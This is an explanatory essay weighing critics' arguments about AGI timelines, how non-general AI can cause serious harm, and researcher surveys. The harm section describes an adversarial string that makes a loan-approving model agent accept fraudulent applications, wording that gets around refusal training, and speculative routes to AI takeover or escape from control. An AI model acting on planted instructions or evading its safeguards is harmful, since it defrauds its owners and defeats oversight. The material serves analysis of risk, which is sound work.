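LeCun makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where manipulating symbols is a large part of the reasoning. Outside those fields, he said in Seoul, today's AI mostly replays knowledge that people have already built up, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. The exception is a large one, because AI research consists largely of code and mathematics. If language models can do most of that work, they could help find whatever they lack. LeCun expects AI to remain a tool for scientists for a long time, with people choosing the problems as a professor does for a doctoral student, but even a tool could shorten the search for what is missing.

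LeCun's own dates are closer than his criticism might suggest. In 2023 he ruled out AGI within five years, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years"*. By October 2024 he thought world models could bring human-level AI in a decade or so, or around 2034, according to *Meta’s AI chief says world models are key to ‘human-level AI’* (2024). Fortune (2025) also reported his view that world models might take about a decade to mature. In *Learning Abstractions* he gives no year, but says he has no doubt machines will eventually match people in all domains and that the field first needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs". In September 2026 he told computer-vision researchers that AI still had far to go and advised them to stop working on language models, according to a Chinese transcript of the lecture, 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

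The 2024 estimate falls within Hassabis's range of 2030 to 2035. The two men disagree more about how much of today's technology AGI will use than about when it will arrive.

### What one good performance shows

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once headed MIT's AI laboratory, argues that people judge machines as they judge one another. In a 2017 essay he imagined someone saying a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park. Listeners would rightly assume the speaker also knows the shape of a frisbee and roughly how far a person can throw one. An image-labelling program of the time could produce the same caption without knowing either.

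Today's chatbots can answer both questions, so the example is out of date, but its reasoning still holds. A machine's abilities may not come in the combinations we are used to seeing in people. A lawyer who has passed the bar exam can normally remember a client from last week, but a chatbot that passes it may not be able to. LeCun made a similar point in April 2026, when he said that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). A robot's body can also mislead people, who expect a hand with five fingers to be able to tie shoelaces. Brooks said that a robot's appearance "makes a promise about what it can do", as quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by roboticist Rodney Brooks*.

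This argument weakens any forecast that extends a trend in one kind of work to all others. Time horizons, for instance, are measured largely on software tasks. If they reach several months by 2028, that will be strong evidence of what AI can do in software but much weaker evidence of what it can do in nursing.

Brooks also thinks forecasters confuse research with deployment. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he estimated that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Software then typically needs 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. In 1987, he attended his first talk about a car that drove itself on a German motorway. Most people did not see such cars as practical until a US government-sponsored race in 2007, and he first rode in a forerunner of today's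 Waymo cars in 2012.

His software example is less convincing. He dates the success of Linux, a free operating system begun in 1991, to Microsoft's adoption of it in 2012, but by then it already ran much of the internet. ChatGPT also spread far faster than his rule would suggest. Even if AGI is deployed slowly, it could still be built in a laboratory soon.

Under Brooks's rule for research, an idea that is new today would get a solid demonstration between 2036 and 2046. That could happen sooner if the missing idea is already being developed. LeCun has worked on learning from video for over 15 years, so an idea like his could be close to a solid demonstration. Brooks himself has been much more cautious. In Martin Ford's 2018 book of interviews, he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2200.

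In November 2026, Brooks made the more modest claim, in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, that neural networks and reinforcement learning may reach a limit, though nobody knows when. He compares them to steam power, which transformed one industry after another for almost 200 years, until about 1900, when it stopped being the best answer to new problems. He wants researchers to start on successors now, because new methods take decades to become practical.

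### Problems unlike the training data

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalize well among familiar cases but unreliably beyond them. In a 1998 experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. It correctly copied even numbers it had never seen, but when given an odd number such as 1111, it output 1110. A person would have learned the rule "copy the input". The network had learned each digit separately, and because every even binary number ends in 0, it had only learned to produce 0 as the last digit.

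Marcus saw the same weakness in much larger networks. *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) discusses a model that trained on 50 million arithmetic records and still made mistakes when multiplying large numbers. Someone who knows long multiplication can apply it to numbers of any length, given enough time and paper. Marcus wrote that 70% accuracy would be great for basketball free throws but is terrible for multiplication. In a 2022 essay for Nautilus, he had argued that deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, is best suited to tasks where rough results are good enough.

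Later models became much better at mathematics, partly by writing code and using programs that check proofs. Marcus has long recommended combining neural networks with symbolic software like this. He could count the models' success as support for his approach, but it also means that the remedy he proposed is arriving quickly. After OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that the new system might be a real step toward AGI, or might be a clever use of proof-checking software that would not carry over to other fields. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither the method nor the failure rate.

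In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Marcus (2026) called the proof truly amazing in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. He argued that with AGI, nobody would have needed the mathematician. This is a fair reason to say that AGI has not arrived, but weaker evidence that it is far away, because the amount of guidance could fall quickly.

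Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, studies whether a system has grasped a concept or found a shortcut. In 2024 she and Martha Lewis tested people and GPT models on puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" They then rearranged the alphabet and gave solvers the new order. People still did well, but the models' accuracy fell sharply. This suggested the models had relied partly on the familiar alphabet instead of the general idea of a next letter.

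By 2025 the evidence was more mixed. Mitchell and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 could match human accuracy on a set of abstract puzzles presented as text. But when asked for the rule behind each answer, o3 more often than people gave one based on surface features that happened to fit the examples. In August 2026 Mitchell was still arguing that AI does not think or reason as people do and that researchers need better ways to measure machine cognition, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). Her argument gives no date for AGI, but it makes a high test score weaker evidence that AGI is near, unless the score holds up when the puzzles change.

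### Learning that continues after release

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for work on reinforcement learning, is an unusual critic of large language models because many people who expect AGI soon rely on his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Brooks summarizes Sutton's argument in *A Better Lesson*: throughout the field's 70 years, more computation and less built-in knowledge have always won out.

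Sutton thinks language models only half follow this advice, because they use enormous computing power but start from what people have written, which is a form of human knowledge. In a September 2025 interview, he argued that animals learn what will happen by pursuing goals, seeing the results of their actions and changing their behavior throughout their lives, while language models learn what a person would say. In an April 2025 essay, he and David Silver argued that this kind of experience would become the main source of AI's progress, since the supply of useful human data is limited.

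Continual learning is also technically difficult. In work first released in 2023, Sutton and colleagues trained a standard neural network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, which was about as accurate as a much simpler model. The network had gradually become worse at learning new tasks. When the researchers kept resetting a small number of little-used units, it continued to learn well, so the problem may be solvable.

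Companies already let models learn by trial and error before release, and give them notes and long documents to consult afterwards. Sutton objects that consulting these leaves the model itself unchanged. A new employee who relied entirely on notes might manage office procedures but would struggle to learn to calm an angry customer. Nobody yet knows how many jobs could be done with notes alone.

Despite his criticism, Sutton has not given an especially late forecast. In 2015 he gave human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. These figures match those of Jones, the more alarmed of the two invented forecasters.

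### Why a later date need not mean less concern

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, expects AGI to need breakthroughs and has spent years urging people to prepare for it. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he listed abilities that AI still lacked, including understanding language with common sense, building new concepts on earlier ones, and discovering the high-level actions that make long plans manageable. He thought superhuman AI would probably arrive within his children's lifetime.

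Russell thinks the missing breakthroughs do not rule out an early date for AGI. He recalls that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that a leading expert may be unable to see a breakthrough coming, although one case cannot establish how often breakthroughs come early.

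He also argues that preparation should begin even if AGI is decades away. If astronomers found a large asteroid that would hit Earth in fifty years, people would not wait until year 49 to prepare. When to start depends on how long preparation takes as well as when AGI will arrive. If AGI is 40 years away and finding a reliable way to control it takes 30 years, the research must begin within ten years. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a Cambridge programme on AI's future, told Barfield in 2025 that people would plan for a chance of aliens arriving by 2030.

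LeCun shares Russell's view that AGI needs breakthroughs but draws the opposite conclusion about risk. He is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Their disagreement doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. LeCun thinks better design and oversight can prevent dangerous behavior, while Russell thinks nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of a machine more capable than people.

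### What would count against each claim

Each critic's claim implies something that AI should be unable to do without a new discovery.

| Researcher | Ability said to be missing | Observation that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Predicting the physical results of actions and planning with those predictions | A robot run by a language model, with no separate world model, clears the table and loads the dishwasher in homes it has never seen |
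| Brooks | Broad competence behind an impressive performance | A general-purpose robot goes from its first solid demonstration to useful work in a million homes within five years |
| Marcus | Reliable reasoning about unfamiliar cases | AI systems do eight of the ten tasks in his bet by the end of 2027 |
| Mitchell | Concepts that carry over to new situations | A model matches people on newly invented puzzles, still does so when researchers disguise them, and states the right rules |
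| Sutton | Continual learning from experience | A model with fixed weights and written notes improves as much over six months in a new job as a human recruit does |
| Russell | Building new concepts and high-level plans | A larger version of today's systems develops a new scientific theory and plans years of research with it, without expert guidance |

Marcus agreed on the terms of his test with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, in December 2024. The tasks include writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, mastering a new video game within hours and making a Nobel-level discovery. The other researchers have not agreed to the tests beside their names, though LeCun has suggested something close to the one beside his. He points out that a ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher with almost no instruction, and a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours. Companies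 have billions of hours of driving data but no car that can drive itself everywhere.

A single success would not settle most of these claims. A robot that worked in one kitchen might have trained on hundreds like it, so it should be tested in homes the developer did not choose. The robot's design also matters, because if a company got it to work by adding a JEPA-style world model to a chatbot, LeCun would be right about the missing part, even if the chatbot did everything else.

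### The reply from those who expect AGI soon

People who expect AGI soon point out that critics have often said AI lacked an ability shortly before it gained it. In 2022 LeCun doubted that even a distant successor to GPT-3 could learn from text that a phone on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody bothers to write this down. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. Large language models have also gained much of the language ability on Russell's 2019 list, and a model that can write and run code can now do the multiplication that Marcus used as an example.

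This pattern has plausible explanations. More varied training data leaves fewer problems outside a model's experience, and a larger network can store rules that a smaller one approximates badly. Further training by trial and error rewards whatever reasoning leads to correct answers, even if no person wrote it down. On this view, an ability that seems missing is often only weak, and more training will strengthen it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the Riemann proof and several other major results from ten days in November, although people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. At Davos in January, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would do Nobel-level research in multiple fields within two years.

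Critics can reply that the quickest gains have come where a computer can check the answer, an exception LeCun already allows. Robots are a harder test. Today's best robots can do complex tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail at others, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The summary also mentions an early sign of progress, in which Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, although nobody had trained it for that task. Because the model didn't fully succeed, either side could cite the result.

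The two sides also count discoveries differently. Some people consider training language models to reason by trial and error, which became widespread after 2024, a new method, while others consider it ordinary engineering. If it was a discovery, the critics were right that AI needed one, but it arrived within a few years of ChatGPT. Three more discoveries would delay AGI by 30 years if they had to come one after another and each took a decade. If laboratories worked on all three at once and the slowest took four years, AGI could arrive around 2030, close to Hassabis's date.

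## The argument that AI can do serious harm without being general

People already use AI systems that fall short of AGI to give medical advice, screen tenants and write software, and they will go on doing so whether AGI needs three more discoveries or none. The argument that such systems can do serious harm has two premises:

1. The harm an AI system can do depends on its ability in at least one domain, on how widely people use it or what it can reach, and on how weak the safeguards around it are.
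2. A system can have enough ability, enough users or reach, and weak enough safeguards without being general.

It follows that an AI system can do serious harm without being general.

"General" here means meeting a definition of AGI. A chatbot that can discuss subjects as different as tax law and cookery is still not general if it cannot learn a new job. "Reach" means whatever the system can act on, such as a bank account or a valve in a chemical plant. "Safeguards" include measures by the developer, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and checks by other people, such as a pharmacist questioning an odd dose.

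More of one condition can partly make up for less of another. A program with little ability can do great damage if it controls enough, but a program that could design a deadly virus harms nobody if it stays on a locked computer. The argument also shows only that serious harm can come before AGI. Someone who predicts that it will must also claim that people will deploy such a system before AGI exists and that the safeguards will fail.

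### From Wiener to "mediocre AI"

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) observed that machines often outdo people at a task without being more intelligent, because they are faster and more precise. One checkers program of the time could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training, although it was still clumsy in the endgame. Wiener expected the human brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time, so his warning does not assume a machine that matches people's general intelligence.

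Wiener thought speed was a large part of the danger. People can correct a machine only if they understand what it is doing in time to intervene, and a fast machine may finish before they do. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have switched the factory off on any day, but he didn't know he needed to. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games, and then wins on points even though the nation does not survive.

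Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, worried more about misplaced trust. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's sentences into questions. His 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which *The Limits of Computation* quotes at length, describes his surprise at how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the program. ELIZA could do very little, so the effect came from what its users believed about it. Weizenbaum (1972) had already argued more generally, in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, that most of the harm computers could do depended more on the properties people attributed to them than on what they could actually do.

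He was also troubled by the huge programs that governments and armies relied on. Teams wrote them over many years, and most of the programmers had left by the time the programs came into use. Nobody then knew all the rules a program followed, and nobody could change it much without the risk of breaking it. Officials still acted on its output, and nobody took responsibility for the result. In a passage of the 1976 book quoted on the website Edge, Weizenbaum wrote that a computer becomes indispensable to any structure it is thoroughly integrated with. He concluded that people ought not to give computers some tasks, such as judging court cases, even if the computers sometimes reached the right decision.

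In spring 2023, Marcus applied the argument to language models in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. His near-term concern was "mediocre AI" rather than superintelligent machines. He meant AI that is unreliable but widely deployed, with many users and broad access to the world. He wrote that the critical variable is often power, which in practice means access, and that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. He still regarded language models as an "off-ramp" from the road to AGI.

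A later version of the argument, Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, holds that an expert with bad intentions could develop a new biological weapon with a model that is powerful only in biology, and that large-scale hacking does not need AGI either. AI has so far become superhuman in some areas while remaining poor in others, so the article predicts that the first dangers to society as a whole will come from a system that is superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. This uneven progress gives a reason to think the harm could come before AGI, which the two premises alone do not. The argument also complicates the remedy, because training that makes a model's advice safer to follow can also make the model more useful to a hacker.

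### Reliance on unreliable systems

The first step toward this kind of harm is adoption. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) explains why a company might give a job to a system that does it worse than a person. The system is cheap, works at all hours and needs no raises, and managers may believe the publicity about what it can do. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic.

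Next, the system meets a case it cannot handle. An employee would usually ask for help and then learn. Carlini writes that AI systems of early 2025 did neither and went ahead anyway. Finally, nobody corrects the error. If a screening program rejects a tenant, the tenant may never find out why, and so cannot point out that the program confused two people with the same name.

Carlini expects companies to guard against single failures that would cost billions. But he finds it entirely plausible that a billion dollars of harm could be spread across a few hundred million people. For 300 million people, that is about $3 each, too little for most of them to notice, let alone sue over.

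Small error rates add up when many people use a system. Suppose a billion people each ask an AI system one consequential question a week, such as whether two medicines are safe together, and one answer in a thousand is dangerously wrong. The system would give a million dangerous answers a week, or 52 million a year.

The system's intelligence affects this result only through the number of users and the error rate. If a better model errs a tenth as often, and people respond by asking it ten times as many consequential questions, the total is still a million.

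The number of injuries depends on how often people act on dangerous answers and how often those actions hurt someone. If people act on one dangerous answer in ten, and one in a hundred of those actions seriously injures someone, a million dangerous answers a week would cause 1,000 serious injuries. That is a lot of harm, but a country with 50 million users would see only about 50 cases a week, spread across all its hospitals.

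The most important comparison is with what would happen without the AI system. Suppose the same people would otherwise have asked friends or searched the web, and would have received dangerous answers twice as often. They would have suffered 2,000 serious injuries a week, so the system prevents 1,000. If those other sources would have given dangerous answers only half as often as the system, it adds 500 injuries a week. The system gives the same million dangerous answers in both cases, so that number alone is not enough to establish that it does harm on balance.

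In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), Oxford's Adam Bales identifies two ways accidents could get worse overall. AI might make more mistakes than people but be cheap enough for companies to use anyway. Or it might make fewer mistakes but much larger ones, because many services depend on the same system. In the example, the million wrong answers might all concern one common drug. Doctors would probably notice the pattern sooner than if the errors were scattered, but many people would be hospitalized for poisoning in the meantime.

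### Misuse of a narrow ability

An attacker who uses AI needs it to supply something he lacks, which may be skill or just cheap labor. Carlini's example of cheap labor is phishing. Most fraudulent emails are crude, and few people believe them. A message that seems to come from the victim's own boss works much better, but someone has to spend hours or days researching the victim, so such attacks have made sense mainly against rich targets.

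Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that the research costs $200 per victim and one attempt in 50 succeeds. The attacker spends $10,000 for each success, and so needs victims who can lose more than that. If a language model does the same research for 20 cents and the attacks succeed just as often as with the person it replaced, each success costs $10, and almost anyone with a bank account becomes worth attacking. Carlini thought attacks on this scale did not require models much better than those of March 2025.

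The next obstacle is the model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse criminal requests, but attackers have often found wording that gets around this training. Even if nobody could trick a model this way, a harder problem would remain, because the model usually cannot identify who is asking. A programmer who wants to fix a security flaw and a thief who wants to exploit it both need to find it. As Carlini points out, refusing every question that might help a criminal would mean refusing almost everything.

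The attacker still has to do whatever the model cannot. For fraud, this may be very little. For a biological weapon, it includes the laboratory work. As of early 2025, Bales judged that language models probably did not substantially increase the risk that such weapons would spread. A narrow ability is therefore enough for disaster only if the remaining steps are easy or the attacker can already do them, so the expert in Transformer's example is more dangerous than a beginner with the same model.

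Governments can misuse cheap labor too. In 1900, following one dissident took a team of trained people. Camera footage and phone records now contain much of the same information about everyone, and the main remaining cost is paying people to go through it. Carlini adds that people who do this work sometimes refuse or tell a newspaper. Using a language model instead would remove both that expense and that safeguard, and the model would only need to be able to read and sort.

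### Agents with more access than they can handle safely

A chatbot that only answers questions can do harm only through someone who acts on what it writes, but an AI agent can act without that person. It becomes dangerous when its owner connects it to something valuable, such as a payment system. Marcus noted in 2023 that one company, Adept, had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool.

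The agent then has to read material from strangers, which may contain hidden instructions. Carlini, who researches such attacks, imagines a bank that uses a language model to approve business loans. Attackers find a string of odd characters that makes the model approve any application containing it. A human loan officer would see at once that the applications were fraudulent. If the attackers got a thousand loans of $3 million each before anyone noticed, the bank would lose $3 billion.

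Hinton counts identical copies as a great advantage of digital networks, but those copies also share their weaknesses. A meaningless string that fools one copy of a model would fool a thousand copies, while a thousand human loan officers would not all fall for it. Carlini makes a similar point about robots in a warehouse. If one model controlled all the robots, a single false story might be enough to make them smash the stock at the same moment, which no message could persuade every human worker to do.

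Even without an attacker, an agent that orders supplies could ruin its owner in the same way as Wiener's bottle factory, by following its instructions exactly for too long.

Ordinary safeguards would help a great deal. If the bank required a person to sign every loan above $100,000, a thousand fraudulent loans would cost it at most $100 million, a thirtieth of the original loss. But getting signatures would take time, and the bank used the agent partly to save time.

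### Harms that accumulate

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales builds his account of one from three claims. AI causes several distinct harms. Those harms do much more damage together than they would separately. And the total is large enough to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. For two harms A and B, the second claim is that

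H(A and B) > H(A) + H(B)

where H is the amount of damage. The sum on the right is what the two harms would do if each happened alone.

Suppose a health service has 100 spare beds. A cyberattack that closes one hospital would displace 70 patients, and a disease outbreak would send 60 people to hospital. The service has enough beds for either event alone, but if both happen in the same week, 130 patients need beds and 30 go without.

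Bales calls this the exhaustion of societal capacity, and describes other ways one harm can leave people less able to deal with the next. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest that weakens governments. Rich people with private hospitals and gated homes have less reason to fix public services. Disinformation can prevent people from agreeing on what has gone wrong. He acknowledges that one harm can also help prevent others, since a dramatic accident might lead to new rules, but he leaves such cases aside because he wants to understand how things could go badly wrong.

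Most writing on existential risk from AI describes what Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system causes one sudden catastrophe. She also describes accumulative risk, in which several ordinary AI systems each cause a local disturbance. These disturbances spread through the links between markets, governments and armies, and amplify one another. Society gradually loses its ability to correct itself, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse.

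Her illustration is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer believe official announcements, and governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

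Atoosa Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, citing Covid-19 as an example of how fast a local crisis can become global. Her reply is a good reason to expect damage to spread, but a weaker one to think it would be permanent. Covid disrupted almost every country, and most of their economies and institutions recovered. Connections also let one region send food, engineers and vaccines to another.

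A second objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that the world is this complicated, and that governments should therefore look for warning signs in many sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. She also proposes computer simulations to test the account. Until such work is done, her scenario shows that the steps are consistent with one another, but not how likely they are.

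### What extinction and loss of control would require

The argument succeeds for serious harm. Shutting down a country's hospitals for a month, for instance, would take skill at breaking into networks, a connection to the hospitals and poor defenses, but no general ability. Critics can still predict that defenses will hold, or that AI will prevent more harm than it causes, but these predictions don't rule out serious harm from AI that isn't general.

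Extinction is much harder to cause. The damage would have to reach everyone, including people in remote places, and prevent any recovery. Marcus described how AI-assisted terrorism might lead to nuclear war or a terrible pandemic, but he wrote only that many people could die and that humans might not literally disappear.

Bales offers three routes from a polycrisis to an existential catastrophe and calls all of them speculative. A few people or countries might gain so much power that nobody could take it back. Competition might push companies and governments to hand over one decision after another until AI systems effectively ran society. Or a weakened society might fail to stop AI systems that tried to seize control. The last two routes are doubtful examples of AI causing catastrophe without being general, because AI that outperforms people at a growing range of tasks, or that can plan and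 carry out a takeover, may be close to AGI or beyond it.

Transformer states that loss of control does rely on AGI, but this is too sweeping, because people can lose control of a system that is not trying to escape. Wiener's factory owner lost control for six months, and Weizenbaum's officials depended on programs they could neither understand nor remove. But a factory stops when it goes bankrupt, and a government can eventually replace a bad program. Loss of control is permanent only if the system can defeat efforts to stop it or people will never be able to manage without it.

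Carlini thinks that if AI ever kills everyone, it will have done other very bad things first. If so, extinction cannot be more likely than those earlier harms. He acknowledges that this assumes fairly gradual progress. If AI went from generally capable to far more capable than people in a few days or weeks, as in the fastest versions of an intelligence explosion, there might be no time for the lesser harms to appear first.

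### The false alarm over GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI created GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. The company at first withheld the full version for fear that people would misuse it, then released it later that year. OpenAI held a dinner in San Francisco to discuss the implications, and Carlini went as Google's representative to argue that the caution was unreasonable. He later judged that GPT-2 had harmed no one.

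Skeptics can reasonably ask why they should believe the next warning. If people raise the alarm over every new model, it is hard to tell from their warnings which models are dangerous.

Carlini replies that he was right about GPT-2 for the wrong reasons. The model was harmless only because it was incompetent, and the people who worried about what similar tools might do in future had the better argument. This fits the first premise, since wide access to a system does little damage if the system can do almost nothing. It also fits the case of mediocre AI, because a system's mistakes can hurt many people only if it is good enough for them to rely on, and few people would have asked GPT-2 about their medicines.

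However, this reply can excuse any false alarm, because someone can always say that the model was still too weak to cause the predicted harm. To avoid this, anyone giving a warning has to state in advance which harm they expect at which level of ability. Carlini partly does this when he writes that mass surveillance would need slightly better models than those of March 2025, and mass unemployment considerably better ones. He also gives at least a 10% chance that US unemployment will exceed 10% by March 2030 if nobody intervenes.

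Disinformation is a harder case for the argument than GPT-2. By early 2025, according to the research Bales cites, language models could write text about as persuasive as a person's, and hundreds of millions of people could use them. Yet disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on election results. The models were too capable for weakness to explain this. One possible reason is that propagandists already had plenty of text but too few readers who would believe it. A new ability does much harm only if the lack of it was what had stopped people from doing that harm.

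### Why people with different timelines agree

The premises include no claim about when AGI will arrive, so people with very different forecasts can accept them. In 2023 Marcus remarked that he and Hinton rarely agreed even partially. He endorsed Hinton's description of catastrophe as "not inconceivable", but still rejected the idea that language models would lead to AGI.

| Researcher | View of AI's progress | View of the danger |
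|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Superintelligence in about 2036 | Cyberattacks and engineered viruses, and machines that escape control |
| Carlini | Language models will become much more capable | Cheap attacks, surveillance and unemployment first; extinction less likely and later |
| Marcus | Language models are a detour from the road to AGI | Unreliable systems in wide use, and criminals who exploit them |
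| LeCun | Human-level AI in around 2034, by his 2024 estimate | No worry about extinction |

People can expect AGI early without expecting catastrophe, as LeCun's row shows, although his remark was about extinction and does not rule out lesser harms. Marcus's row shows that people can also have doubts about AGI without thinking AI is safe. Someone who rejects the whole argument needs a reason to think that the systems will lack dangerous abilities, that few people will depend on them or that safeguards will hold.

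Hinton and Marcus agree on less than it seems, because they fear different things. Carlini, who like Hinton expects rapid progress, says that the more the technology impresses him, the more he worries about society. Much of Marcus's concern comes from the technology's failures. A model that almost never made factual errors and was excellent at finding software flaws would give Marcus less reason to fear mediocre AI but Carlini more reason to fear attacks.

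## What surveys of AI researchers show

Hinton, Legg, LeCun and the other researchers whose forecasts make the news are not a random sample of their field. Journalists ask famous people for dates, and a prediction of AGI by 2029 makes a better story than one for 2090. Surveys reach hundreds or thousands of researchers whom journalists don't interview. On average, they give later dates than most of the well-known researchers, but how much later depends heavily on how the question is worded.

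### Early polls

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States how long computers would take to match adult human intelligence. The most common answer, given by 25%, was more than 50 years. At a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, 123 people answered a similar question about simulating every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty chose more than 50 years and another fifty chose never.

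In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) collected these results and added their own poll from 2012 and 2013. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI in its older, easier sense of machines that do most professions at least as well as a typical person. The years below are the median answers.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
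|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The most-cited authors are the closest these surveys come to a sample of long-time researchers. Müller and Bostrom describe them as senior and older than the average academic. Their median estimate was 2050, the same as the Greek researchers' and ten years later than that of the AGI conference attendees. They gave a 50% chance that machines would greatly surpass every person in most professions within 30 years of reaching the first milestone, while the AGI group gave 90%.

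The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 replies, so it had a large influence on the overall median of 2040. The computer scientist Toby Walsh pointed out this influence in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), and conjectured that experts in AI and robotics who did not focus on AGI would be more cautious.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Grace's team asks some of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and others about full automation of labor, which covers every occupation.

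| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2022 survey closed in August, three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey ran in October, so Hinton and Bengio changed their minds at about the same time as their field did. The larger sample in 2023 does not explain the change. Grace and colleagues invited authors from six publications instead of two, but those who had published in the original two gave almost the same HLMI date as everyone else.

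A separate team surveyed researchers in late 2019 and got a similar result to the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the researchers' combined forecast, a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every or almost every human task by 2060. The team also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016. Their forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change may be due to chance.

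AI Impacts conducted the newest survey in the series in 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that expected dates moved closer again after 2023. But the respondents answered before GPT-5 and the mathematical results of 2026, so even this survey is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

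Grace's team also asks what would happen once HLMI existed. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. When asked whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, the median respondent chose "about even chance", as in 2016 and 2022, even though the typical forecast for HLMI had moved by over a decade.

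### How thousands of answers become one date

A date such as 2047 is the result of a calculation. The analysts first fit a curve to each respondent's three points, using a standard family of curves called gamma distributions. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for its scale, so it usually passes close to the three points without going exactly through them. Then they average the curves:

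F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

where n is the number of respondents and F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that the event will have happened within t years. The published date is the year when F reaches 50%.

Suppose only two people, Garcia and Lee, had answered in 2023. Garcia gave 2028, 2033 and 2043 as the years for 10%, 50% and 90%. Lee gave 2043, 2073 and 2123. This table shows a few values from their curves.

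| | By 2033 | By 2043 | By 2073 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | 50% | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| Lee | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| Average | 26% | 50% | 75% |

The combined forecast is a 50% chance by 2043. Neither person holds that view, since Garcia is almost sure the machines will exist by then and Lee is almost sure they won't. The date is also ten years earlier than the average of their two medians, 2053.

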